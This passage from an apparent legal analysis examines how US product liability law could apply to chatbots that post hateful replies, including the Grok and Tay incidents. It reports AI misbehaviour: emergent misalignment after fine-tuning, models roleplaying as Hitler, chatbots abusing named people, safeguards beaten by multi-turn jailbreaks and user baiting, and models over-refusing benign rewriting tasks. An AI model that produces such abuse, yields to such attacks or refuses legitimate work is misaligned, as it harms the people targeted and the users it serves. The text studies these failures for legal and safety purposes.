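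A company that calls an outburst an accident is presumably trying to look less blameworthy, which may help it against a claim of negligence or punitive damages. But under strict liability for a manufacturing defect, the claimant has to prove that the outburst was an accident, and a careful review process would not be a defence for xAI.

xAI's lawyers would have several replies. One is that "intended behavior" is a performance standard, not a design, which might work in Texas. Another is that every user received the same version of Grok, so nothing went wrong with a particular copy.

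A federal court has applied similar reasoning to AI software. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a fatal crash in 2019, in which the driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The claimants did not dispute that they had no evidence that the car differed from its intended design. They asked the court to allow their manufacturing claim anyway, because mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects and experts had not yet worked out how to classify them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) called this argument "specious" and rejected the claim. It wrote that manufacturing defects arise when something goes wrong in making the specific product, as opposed to a defect "throughout an entire line of products". The claims about Autopilot's design and warnings went to trial.

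Taken literally, that sentence would rule out most manufacturing claims about chatbots, because a developer normally gives everyone the same version. It seems too broad as a general rule, because a bad batch of medicine can reach thousands of patients and still have a manufacturing defect, and the Restatement's definition does not limit how many copies may be faulty. The *Benavides* claimants lost mainly because they had nothing to compare the car with. A claimant against xAI would have an approved prompt and xAI's own statement that the live system had deviated.

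xAI could also point out that people had written the instructions on purpose. In May an employee apparently chose the words, and in July the revived lines had once been part of Grok's design. But a factory worker who deliberately puts the wrong part in a car still produces a car that departs from its design. If the factory fits a brake that the company withdrew last year, the car has a manufacturing defect even though an engineer once approved that brake.

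If xAI's explanations are true, "manufacturing defect" is a reasonable label for both incidents, though a court that follows *Benavides* closely might disagree. The most persuasive objection to the label is that the real failure was weak change control. One employee could alter a prompt for every user without approval, and retired code remained where an update could pick it up. Those are failures of design or management, and a claimant could sue over them in negligence. But a badly run factory can also produce a cracked bottle, so they do not rule out a manufacturing defect.

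The manufacturing defect label would not cover everything Grok posted that July. xAI had deliberately added and published the instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, so any post that resulted from that instruction alone came from the design.

### When nothing departed from the plan

In the earlier replay test of the shop's chatbot, everything worked as the shop and the developer had set it up, but the same conversation produced 80 hateful replies in 1,000 runs. The woman happened to be the subject of one such reply.

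California courts can find a manufacturing defect by comparing a product with "other typical units," which gives the plaintiff an argument. If each reply is a unit, the one about her plainly differs from the typical reply. A bottling company is liable for the one bottle in a thousand that leaves its factory cracked, even if it knew the rate and thought it acceptable. The developer likewise should not escape liability by calling a known failure rate part of its design.

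The developer would answer that a crack appears in a product because the factory failed to follow the design, whereas its software picks words partly by chance because the developer designed it to. A closer comparison would be a medicine that is made correctly but gives one patient in a thousand a rash, which courts treat as a problem of design or warning. Google has made a related argument in a father's suit over his son's suicide. According to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), it contends that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability at all.

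The comparison with medicine fits better here because no step in producing the reply went wrong. The shop's customers receive replies from one working system. Treating each reply as a separately manufactured item would make the developer strictly liable for any unusual reply that hurts someone.

A failure rate could still form part of the specification. Suppose the developer finds one hateful reply in 10,000 test conversations and releases the model, and a hidden fault later raises the rate to 20 in 10,000. If the fault adds hateful replies and prevents none, it caused 19 of every 20, or 95%, and the woman can say that it probably caused hers. But if the developer had found 12 in 10,000 before releasing the model, a later rate of 20 in 10,000 would mean the fault caused only 8 of every 20, or 40%. She could not then show that the departure from the specification probably caused her reply.

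So a developer that tolerates more hateful output in testing is less exposed to a manufacturing defect claim than one that sets a strict limit. This perverse result is one reason to judge an accepted failure rate as a matter of design.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

The woman may not know whether anything departed from the plan, since the records belong to the developer and the shop. Section 3 of the Restatement sometimes lets a court infer a defect without proof of a specific one. The incident must have been "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect", and a defect present at the time of sale or distribution must have at least partly caused it.

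This malfunction rule grew out of negligence law. Judge Porter (2026), in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, traces it to an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The passer-by could not know what had happened upstairs, so the court let the jury infer carelessness from the fall. In product cases, a court can consider evidence such as the malfunction itself, its timing, similar accidents and the elimination of other causes.

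Millentine Coates said the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off spontaneously in 2016 and caused her to crash. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit refused to apply the rule because the vehicle still existed. Her expert had recommended taking apart the module that controlled the airbags, but nobody had done so. Porter acknowledged that courts disagree about whether the product must be lost or destroyed. Coates would have lost anyway, because the car was 14 years old and had been through three owners and several repairs, any of which might have introduced the fault.

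Grok's sudden, unprompted "white genocide" replies would fit the rule much better. The concern in Porter was that manufacturers could be blamed for faults others introduced after a car left the factory. But Grok remained on systems xAI controlled, and the altered prompt was only hours old.

It is hard to say whether the product is still available, because the developer may have the old prompt and model, but the woman cannot simply inspect them as Coates's experts could inspect the car. If a court orders the developer to hand them over, it can reasonably expect the woman to look for a specific defect. If the developer has deleted them, the reason for the malfunction rule applies fully.

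Section 3 is a poor fit for a single hateful reply from a chatbot that is otherwise behaving normally. In *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, a 2004 Texas case about a pickup truck that caught fire, Justice Hecht objected that section 3 is too loose. Vehicle fires have many causes besides defects. He would have required evidence that the accident would not ordinarily have happened without a defect. Hateful replies cannot meet that standard, because a language model can produce them while working exactly as its developer built it, especially when users bait it.

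Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), a note from a law firm that defends manufacturers, reports that a court rejected the malfunction theory where the failure was a known risk of the product. A developer would make the same argument, and could point to its own published warnings that the model may produce offensive text. But the woman could use those warnings in a design claim as evidence that the developer had foreseen the risk.

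Claimants must produce evidence of a defect even when the product is technically complex. Beglinger (2019), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, discusses a patient who used the malfunction theory against the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot after his surgeons had to finish the operation with ordinary instruments. He lost because he offered no expert evidence of a defect. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a woman who blamed a Tesla touchscreen for her accident lost for the same reason. A federal court in New York held in her case that claims about complex software and vehicle controls require an expert.

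No American court appears to have decided whether a chatbot had a manufacturing defect. In one of the most similar jury cases, the first US trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, jurors voted 9–3 that the car had no such defect, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The verdict is weak evidence about software, because Tesla also argued that the driver had drunk alcohol and that Autopilot might not have been on.

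*xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (MLex, 2026) reports that Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI includes a manufacturing claim. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists claims for defective design and failure to warn, but none for a manufacturing defect, in two prominent Florida suits against OpenAI. One was brought by the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting, and the other by the state's attorney general. Leaving out a manufacturing claim is sensible when the complaint is that ChatGPT worked as OpenAI had built it.

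## Testing for a design defect

A chatbot that works exactly as designed can still be defective if its developer should have designed it differently. The lawyer for the woman abused by the shop's chatbot would therefore not need to prove that there was a botched update or an unapproved prompt. Depending on the state, the lawyer would have to persuade a jury that a safer design was feasible, or that the chatbot was more dangerous than ordinary people would expect.

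### The risk-utility and consumer expectations tests

Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its usefulness. California jurors consider how severe and how likely the harm is, whether a safer alternative was feasible, and what that alternative's cost and disadvantages would have been, according to a law firm's guide, *CACI 1204 Risk-Benefit Test*. The reasoning resembles negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. According to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024), the drafters of the 1998 Restatement acknowledged that their design rule moved back towards Hand's formula.

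The consumer expectations test is older and appears simpler. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, requires the claimant to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, and that it did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. She must also prove that she was harmed and that the product's failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm. She doesn't need to offer an alternative design, and the developer can't defend itself with expert testimony that the benefits outweighed the risks.

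Courts limit the test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California explained that ordinary people can expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight, but don't know how its parts should behave in every kind of collision. The woman would argue that jurors can likewise use everyday experience to judge a shop's chatbot that insults a stranger for her religion. It would not matter that she had never opened the chat, because California treats anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable as a user of the product.

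The developer would reply that people who know nothing about filters can't form a sensible expectation about how a model should respond to dozens of hostile users. It could add that the public has learned what baited chatbots do from ten years of news about Tay and Grok. Oddly, that second argument would make a defect harder to prove as the industry's record got worse, because consumers would expect less. The woman's argument is strongest where nobody baited the chatbot.

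Clune surveyed the tests that American jurisdictions use. These are the main groups:

| Test | What the claimant must prove | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect | Seven states, including Nevada and Oklahoma |
| Risk-utility with an alternative design | The risks outweighed the benefits, and a reasonable alternative design existed | Sixteen jurisdictions, including Texas, Georgia and Minnesota |
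| Either test | Whichever of the two she chooses | Five states, including Pennsylvania and Washington |
| Test depends on complexity | Risk-utility if jurors would need an expert, otherwise either | California, Florida, Arizona and Colorado |

Another five states give jurors the consumer expectations instruction but still require the claimant to show an alternative design. Henderson and Twerski drafted this requirement for the Restatement, and in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* they defend it as the majority position. Any majority is narrow, because roughly half of the 51 jurisdictions in Clune's survey require an alternative in all or nearly all design cases. Several others require one in some cases.

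The burden of proof can matter more than the choice of test. In California, a claimant who uses the risk-utility test has to show that the design caused her injury during a foreseeable use. The developer must then prove that the design is not defective. This helps the woman considerably, because the developer has the test results and the logs. In Texas, she would have to prove that a safer alternative design existed, probably with an expert witness.

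She does have one advantage everywhere, which is that the developer already sells the alternative. This optional filter stopped about 95% of the hateful replies in the replay test. The parties would dispute whether the developer should have left it optional. New York's highest court considered a similar choice in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), after a reversing school bus injured a woman in a bus yard. The bus company had chosen not to buy an alarm that sounded in reverse. The court ruled for the manufacturer, reasoning that the company knew its buses well, that they were reasonably safe without the alarm in some normal uses, and that the company could judge its own needs.

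A small shop is a less expert buyer than a bus company and may not know how much an edgy prompt raises the risk. The developer could fairly say that a chatbot with a polite prompt is safe enough without the filter. So the woman's best proposal is probably a narrow one, such as software that won't run an edgy prompt while the filter is off.

A company's repairs can also help show that a safer design was feasible. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) quotes xAI's statement that after the "MechaHitler" posts it had "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse". Federal courts don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, but they may admit evidence of the repair if the company denies that a safer design was feasible.

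### What the safer designs cost

A claimant can criticise several of the developer's choices, and each safer alternative has a price.

| Design choice | Safer alternative | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Remove hateful text before training | Less text to learn from, and perhaps a poorer grasp of what hatred looks like |
| Fine-tuning | Train more gently, then test and correct | Some skill at the task, and time for testing |
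| Tone instructions | Forbid edgy instructions, or allow them only with a filter | A blander chatbot with fewer jokes and strong opinions |
| Learning from or copying users' posts | Keep the model fixed, and instruct it not to match hostile posts | Slower updates and stiffer conversation |
| Output filter | Check every draft reply | Delay, and harmless replies blocked |

Cleaning the training data is only a partial remedy. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that developers can filter the text with software but cannot vet it all by hand. They cite research in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" in nearly a quarter of test outputs. Later training in following instructions makes a model more useful but also more likely to follow harmful ones.

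The benefits of good initial training data may not last either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose initial training data differed in what it contained about AI behaviour. The data affected how the models behaved at first, but after fine-tuning on bad examples, all four became broadly misaligned, meaning that their behaviour conflicted with what their developer or users wanted. The experiment was not about racist text, so it is only indirect evidence that removing such text from the initial data would give little protection against a later training mistake.

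**Fine-tuning.** *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that a mistake in fine-tuning can affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with code that had hidden security holes. None of the examples was about politics or history. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the fine-tuned model sometimes chose leading Nazis and praised them. When the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the researchers no longer found the effect in their tests.

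The misalignment may only have been hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the classroom version of the training data and found significant misalignment on some questions when the test prompts resembled the training examples. A developer that tested only with ordinary questions could easily have missed it.

These experiments are relevant to what a developer can foresee, but the effect is not universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-source models, and found it to be more severe in larger models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, and found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would go wrong.

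Predicting the effect from the training data alone is harder. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models and 32 fine-tuning datasets. Each asked whether a dataset would make a model noticeably worse in some respect, such as deception or flattery. On a balanced set where guessing would score 50%, two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored 48.8% and 51.0%. A method built for the task scored 69.7%.

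A developer that fine-tunes a model today can't plausibly claim that the general risk was unforeseeable, although a particular dataset could still surprise it. The reasonable precaution is to test the model after each round of fine-tuning with the kinds of prompts customers will write.

The remedies look easy to apply. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping the training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the model's performance at its task. Where a developer can't inspect the model during training, making smaller adjustments at each step removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) repaired one misaligned model with 35 steps of training on correct health advice, leaving 0.5% of the measured misalignment.

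**Tone instructions.** An instruction about tone can bring out behaviour that a model learned in training. In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts that each looked harmless but together matched Hitler's biography, and the models began to answer as Hitler. *Conditional misalignment* reports that, when retested, these models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of cases with no system prompt and in 69% when the prompt said "When roleplaying, be funny!" No ordinary developer would train a model this way, so the percentages can't be applied to the shop's chatbot, but they make it hard to assume that an instruction about humour affects only a chatbot's tone.

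The safer alternative would cost almost nothing, since it means deleting a sentence or refusing to accept it. It would have commercial and expressive drawbacks, because some people want a rude chatbot and the shop chose an edgy one expecting customers to enjoy it.

Tay learned abuse from strangers, and xAI blamed part of Grok's July 2025 outburst on instructions to match the tone of a thread. A developer can avoid Tay's problem by keeping the model fixed and reviewing new material before retraining, although the chatbot will then be slower to learn new slang. Copying earlier posts is easier to discourage. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt that contains an instruction that any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier posts by Grok that turn up in search results "must be rejected outright". That instruction could stop Grok from imitating its own worst posts, but it would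 do less to stop it from imitating abuse that other people wrote.

An output filter is the most direct protection, and its drawbacks, such as refusing harmless requests, are the easiest to measure. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models hateful text to rewrite in inoffensive language, a task they ought to accept. The models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Refusal rates were highest on the dataset that named social groups most often, so a filter built on similar models might block someone describing the racism they had suffered.

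Refusal rates vary a great deal. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit people's posts, some of them offensive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 8.89% of the time in one task, and its gpt-5.6-luna refused 0.45%. A developer can evidently reduce refusals, but a low rate might also mean that a model polishes hateful posts.

Some filters also fail to give a usable answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) tested whether eight open models could identify antisemitic posts. Gemma 12B gave no valid yes or no for 15.34% of posts, and three others failed on between 3.55% and 5%. When its filter failed this way, the shop would have to block the chatbot's reply, publish it unchecked or pay someone to read it. More guidance made one model much more reliable, though a filter that writes out its reasoning before deciding makes the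 customer wait longer.

A safeguard's effect can also depend on the language of the prompt. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 matching prompts about social groups in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 of the English prompts, mostly about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. Particular English words most likely triggered the refusals, regardless of what the prompts meant. A safeguard that works this way is a weak alternative design for a shop whose customers write in several languages.

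### Using one model to criticise another

If a competitor's chatbot produces far less hateful output, a claimant can point to it as proof that a safer design was practicable. The best-known comparisons come from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

In March 2025 the ADL published a test of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. According to the ADL, each model received 8,600 queries asking how much it agreed with statements about Jews, Israel and conspiracy theories. Meta's Llama showed the most pronounced bias. Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews* (2025) reports that Meta objected that the test used an older model and required multiple-choice answers, whereas people normally ask open-ended questions. Google objected that the ADL had tested a developer version of Gemini, not the one the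 public uses.

These are good objections if the question is what a user of Meta's or Google's chatbot would have seen. Google's objection is weaker in the shop example, where the woman is suing a developer over a model it licensed to another business. The ADL's research partner, Builders for Tomorrow, campaigns against what it considers anti-Western ideologies, so a defendant would probably question how the group chose the statements.

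The ADL's next test met some of this criticism. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 exchanges, which researchers ran between August and October 2025. They included open-ended questions, longer conversations, images and requests to summarise documents. JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* lists the scores out of 100:

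| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

The gap between 80 and 21 is large enough to suggest that Grok's developer could have done better with methods available at the time. A model scored well by refusing an antisemitic request and explaining why, and badly by going along with it, so the scores don't measure how often the models abuse people. Because the researchers wrote their prompts to resemble those of average users, not bad actors, the scores are also little help in predicting how a chatbot would respond to determined trolls. All six companies have since released newer models, so anyone suing over a recent post would need a new test.

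A ranking also can't show which design choice was at fault. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* mentions that Elon Musk had directed Grok to give "anti-woke" and "politically incorrect" responses. That might explain the low score, but Grok also differs from Claude in its training data, fine-tuning and filters. A replay test on Grok with only that direction removed would be much better evidence.

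Comparing the same model's answers in different languages avoids part of this problem. The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports an ADL test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, with eight prompts and 800 replies from March 2026. All four rejected antisemitic claims less reliably in Persian than in English. When asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a derogatory term in Persian, the models rarely mentioned antisemitism in their Persian replies. A developer would struggle to claim that its technology could not reject such a premise when the same model did so in English, although extending that behaviour to every language might be expensive.

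Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, reports on a subtler bias. Israeli researchers found that popular chatbots were more likely to associate Jewish people with privilege and dominance, and less likely to associate them with warmth. This bias may well do harm across millions of conversations, but any one person would find it very difficult to base a product claim on it.

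### Putting a price on the filter

Hand's formula becomes simple arithmetic when applied to the shop example with invented figures. Suppose the chatbot posts 2,000,000 replies a month. The filter costs $2,000 to run and wrongly blocks 4,000 harmless replies, each of which costs the shop $0.50 in lost sales and annoyed customers. The filter reduces the number of abusive replies that name a real person from 40 a month to two. Each of these abusive replies causes an average loss of $500 for which a court would award money.

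| Each month | Law compensates every loss | Law compensates one in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the filter | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Harmless replies blocked (4,000 × $0.50) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total burden** | **$4,000** | **$4,000** |
| Abusive replies prevented | 38 | 38 |
| **Compensable loss avoided** | **$19,000** | **$1,900** |

If the law compensates everyone the chatbot insults, a $4,000 filter would avoid $19,000 of compensable loss, and leaving it out looks like a design defect. If the law compensates only one person in ten, the filter would avoid $1,900 and is no longer worth its cost, even though the chatbot has insulted the same 40 people. The filter breaks even when eight of the 38 losses are compensable.

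The second column is plausible because American law leaves many insults without a remedy. A court could instead count all the distress that the filter would prevent, whether or not each victim could sue. But a company that considers only its likely payouts will use the lower figure, and has little financial reason to install the filter.

The result also depends on how often the filter wrongly blocks replies. If every loss is compensable, the filter is worth having until it wrongly blocks more than 34,000 replies a month, or 1.7% of the total. That threshold is below the lowest refusal rate in the test of rewriting hateful text. Ordinary questions about deliveries and refunds should trigger far fewer errors than a dataset full of slurs, but the developer would raise the comparison, so the woman's expert would need measurements from real shop conversations.

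A harder problem is deciding what to compare the filter with. In the replay test, removing the edgy instruction cut hateful replies from 80 to 6. If the same proportion holds here, deleting the instruction would reduce the 40 abusive replies to about three and avoid $18,500 of loss, but it would also make the chatbot duller. Adding the filter after that could save at most another $1,500, less than its $4,000 cost. The developer could then argue that its design was fine and that the shop should have changed the prompt.

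The woman answers that the developer has to design for the prompts its customers will foreseeably write. Clune notes that some courts weigh a product's total costs and benefits, while others weigh only those of the missing safety feature. Under the second approach, the filter is worth $19,000 if the jury assumes an edgy prompt and $1,500 if it assumes a polite one. If the software required the filter only for edgy prompts, it would avoid most of the loss without imposing the filter's cost on every other shop.

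### Whether the jury is judging an opinion

Even if the First Amendment does not bar the claim outright, the developer can object that calling an edgy design defective condemns its viewpoint. Under the risk-utility test, jurors have to decide how useful the edginess is. Those who find the jokes offensive will probably think it worthless, while those who find other chatbots preachy may value it highly. The consumer expectations test has a similar problem, since jurors who expected a chatbot to be polite could find it dangerous merely because it mocked their church.

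Published measures of bias don't solve this. The ADL counts some anti-Zionist claims as antisemitic, and where to draw that line is a political dispute. A court that required every chatbot to match Claude's score would take a side in that dispute. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, sometimes deliberately, and warns that political pressure to make them more conservative would also undermine trust. Damages awards could push chatbots in either direction.

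The woman's lawyer can reply by defining the defect without mentioning opinions. The lawyer would claim that the chatbot, as designed, posts abuse about named private people, and that a practicable filter would prevent 95% of it. The claim would be the same whether the chatbot attacked someone for being Muslim, Christian or an atheist. The shop could keep a chatbot that is rude about taxes, celebrities and organised religion, as long as it did not single out a private person for abuse.

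An investigator can check whether the proposed filter is as neutral as the lawyer says by repeating the replay test with only the target's religion or politics changed. Some existing safeguards would do badly on this test. In English, GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the prompts about a "Black person" but 8.9% of those about a "Jewish person", according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models refuse requests about some groups more often than others. If the woman's alternative design protected one religion better than another, the developer could fairly object that she was asking the court to impose a biased design.

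Someone still has to decide which posts count as abuse, and that requires reading them. Courts already make similar judgements in workplace harassment cases, so the claim needs a careful definition of abuse but need not be abandoned. The reply is much less convincing when the output names nobody. A person who calls a chatbot defective because it denies the Holocaust is objecting to what it asserts, and a jury could not agree without condemning the assertion. In the United States, though, most such claims would already have failed for lack of a compensable injury.

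## Weighing what the user did

The developer may answer the design claim by arguing that its chatbot wouldn't have produced hateful output if users hadn't misused it. In the shop example, people noticed an edgy chatbot and tried to make it say something vile. Their behaviour doesn't automatically excuse the companies. It matters whether the companies should have expected it, whether the users changed the product, and whether the person suing is one of those users. Much also depends on exactly what the users typed.

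### A scale of involvement

| What the user did | Likely author of the harm | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked an innocent question | The company whose instruction, model or filter failed | Other people's ordinary questions also get hateful replies |
| Asked a leading question | Mainly the company, because a sound reply would have corrected the premise | The replies to a neutral version of the question |
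| Asked for hateful text | User and company together | The request, and how often the chatbot refuses similar ones |
| Told the chatbot to repeat supplied words | Mainly the user, though the company let the chatbot publish them | The same words in the user's message or profile |
| Joined a coordinated campaign | The organisers and the company, more than any one participant | Shared instructions, matching wording and timing |
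| Worked to defeat the safeguards | Mainly the user, if the effort was unusual | A run of refusals before the hateful reply |

The users who got Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025 belong in the top row, since many had asked about something else entirely. The person who asked Grok whether the Auschwitz gas chambers had begun as disinfection rooms is harder to place, because the question could come from a Holocaust denier or from a pupil who had seen the claim online. The difference hardly matters for judging the company, because both should get the same correct answer.

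A screenshot can put a user in the wrong category, as it could with the people who planted accusations in their X profiles for Grok to repeat. It also leaves out failed attempts. If the logs show that a user got 199 refusals before one hateful reply, the developer can argue that its safeguards nearly always worked, but the woman can respond that the shop had 199 chances to block the account.

A crowd reliably makes more attempts than a single user, but its requests are not necessarily more sophisticated. Will Stancil counted hundreds of X users asking Grok for violent posts about him, and many of them may have made plain requests.

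Users are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the shop's replay test, some replies were still hateful without the baiting.

### Misuse that the company should have expected

A maker can be liable for foreseeable misuse, meaning improper use that it should have expected and designed for. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver drove a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles an hour on tyres that were not safe at that speed, and a tyre failed. A federal appeals court still held Ford liable for not warning about the tyres. Ford had marketed the powerful car to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to drive it that fast.

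*Lugo v. LJN Toys* (1990) is closer to the shop example because the injured person had not misused anything. A child threw a detachable part of a Voltron toy and hit a playmate in the eye. There was evidence that the television cartoon showed the character throwing the same part, and New York's highest court allowed the claim to go to a jury. A shop that advertises its chatbot as edgy likewise gives people a fairly good idea of what to try with it.

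The misuse defence is narrow in some states. California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the only cause of the harm. After Tay, a defendant would find it difficult to describe baiting a public chatbot that way. Scherer wrote within days of Tay's launch that nobody familiar with social media should have been surprised. He predicted that the law would give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption by users, and doubted that asking people not to send Tay racist tweets would have deterred the trolls.

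Tests of safeguards support the view that developers should expect some users to get past them. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues found that people who kept trying over several messages got harmful answers more than 70% of the time. The same defences had stopped all but a few per cent of automated single-message attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 of those attempts, about 3%, succeeded.

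Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that extra filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks on one of its models from 86% to 4.4%. That test was about dangerous weapons, and the other two tests covered many kinds of harmful request on models that are now old, so none of the rates applies directly to racist abuse from a shop's chatbot.

Low failure rates also become less reassuring as the crowd grows. Suppose 100 people each hold a conversation like the one in the shop's replay test, where the filter cut the rate of hateful replies from 8.0% to 0.4%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one hateful reply is:

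- without the filter, 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%
- with the filter, 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%

The developer can fairly say that even a good filter would probably let a hateful reply through eventually. But the law requires only a reasonable design, and the filter reduces the expected number of hateful replies from eight to 0.4.

### Whether a chatbot is like a spreadsheet

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, thinks developers shouldn't have to answer for what users do. He argued in a May 2026 podcast interview that Microsoft isn't liable when a money launderer uses Excel, so an AI company shouldn't be blamed when a criminal uses its technology. In his view, the developer isn't "in a position to know exactly how their product is being used", as De Vynck reports in *Who takes responsibility for AI?*.

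Developers have some case for leniency because they sell general-purpose tools to enormous numbers of people and cannot predict each conversation. Scherer made the related argument in 2016 that the rules of politeness vary too much between situations and cultures for anyone to program them all in advance, and that restricting what a system learns may also stop it learning good things.

But a money launderer who uses Excel supplies the figures and decides what to do with the spreadsheet, while someone who baits a chatbot may type one line and get back a paragraph of abuse that nobody had written before. The shop's chatbot also posted its output on the shop's page, whereas Excel doesn't publish its results from Microsoft's account.

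Sacks's point about knowledge is weaker for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers. Microsoft may never see a spreadsheet on a customer's computer, but a company that hosts a chatbot can run every message through a filter before anyone reads the reply. The company therefore has a chance to act that a spreadsheet maker usually lacks, though the filter may not understand each user's intentions, and closer monitoring would reduce users' privacy.

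The comparison works best when a user supplies the exact words. Grok, for example, was doing something close to copying and pasting when it repeated text from someone's profile. The comparison works badly when an innocent question gets a racist answer, because the user did nothing wrong.

Gabriel Weil, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would hold the companies that design AI responsible. He told De Vynck that the people who best understand the risks work inside those companies, and that making the companies bear the risk would give them "all the incentives they need" to reduce it. Weil is arguing for new legislation because he thinks existing law may not be enough as AI systems act more independently, for example when a business owner tells an AI agent to increase profits and it commits fraud.

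### Whether the users altered the product

A manufacturer has a stronger defence when someone changes the product after buying it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, despite evidence that the company knew how its customer used the machine. The judges did not think a manufacturer had to design safety features that nobody could get round.

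A user who defeats a chatbot's safeguards differs from the employer who cut the hole, though the developer might compare the two. Typing a message normally doesn't change the model's weights, the system prompt or the filter, so the next customer gets the same chatbot. A chatbot is also meant to accept whatever people type. Tay is a partial exception, because users' tweets changed what it had learned, but Microsoft had designed it to learn from strangers.

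Someone who downloads an open model and retrains it to stop refusing racist requests has altered it in a much more ordinary sense. If the retrained version produces abuse aimed at someone, the original developer has a good argument against liability, at least in a state that follows *Robinson*. Courts in some other states would also ask whether the developer should have foreseen the change.

The shop's instruction to be edgy is closer to an ordinary setting, assuming the developer let customers write instructions. The missing filter was also a setting. New York makes an exception to *Robinson* when a manufacturer deliberately built a product to work without a safety feature, as in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a case about a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The woman could argue that a model with an optional filter is like that forklift. The developer would instead cite the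 bus alarm ruling, in which the court trusted an informed buyer to decide.

### Intervening causes and the Florida State University suit

An intervening cause is something that happens after the defendant's conduct and helps cause the harm. It can relieve the defendant of liability if it was extraordinary enough, but usually not if it was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked cannot easily avoid liability by blaming the burglar. Companies install output filters partly because people bait chatbots, so a company without a filter has a weak defense if it blames the user for baiting its chatbot.

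The defence is much stronger when a user goes on to shoot someone, as the ruling on the Buffalo murders showed for social media.

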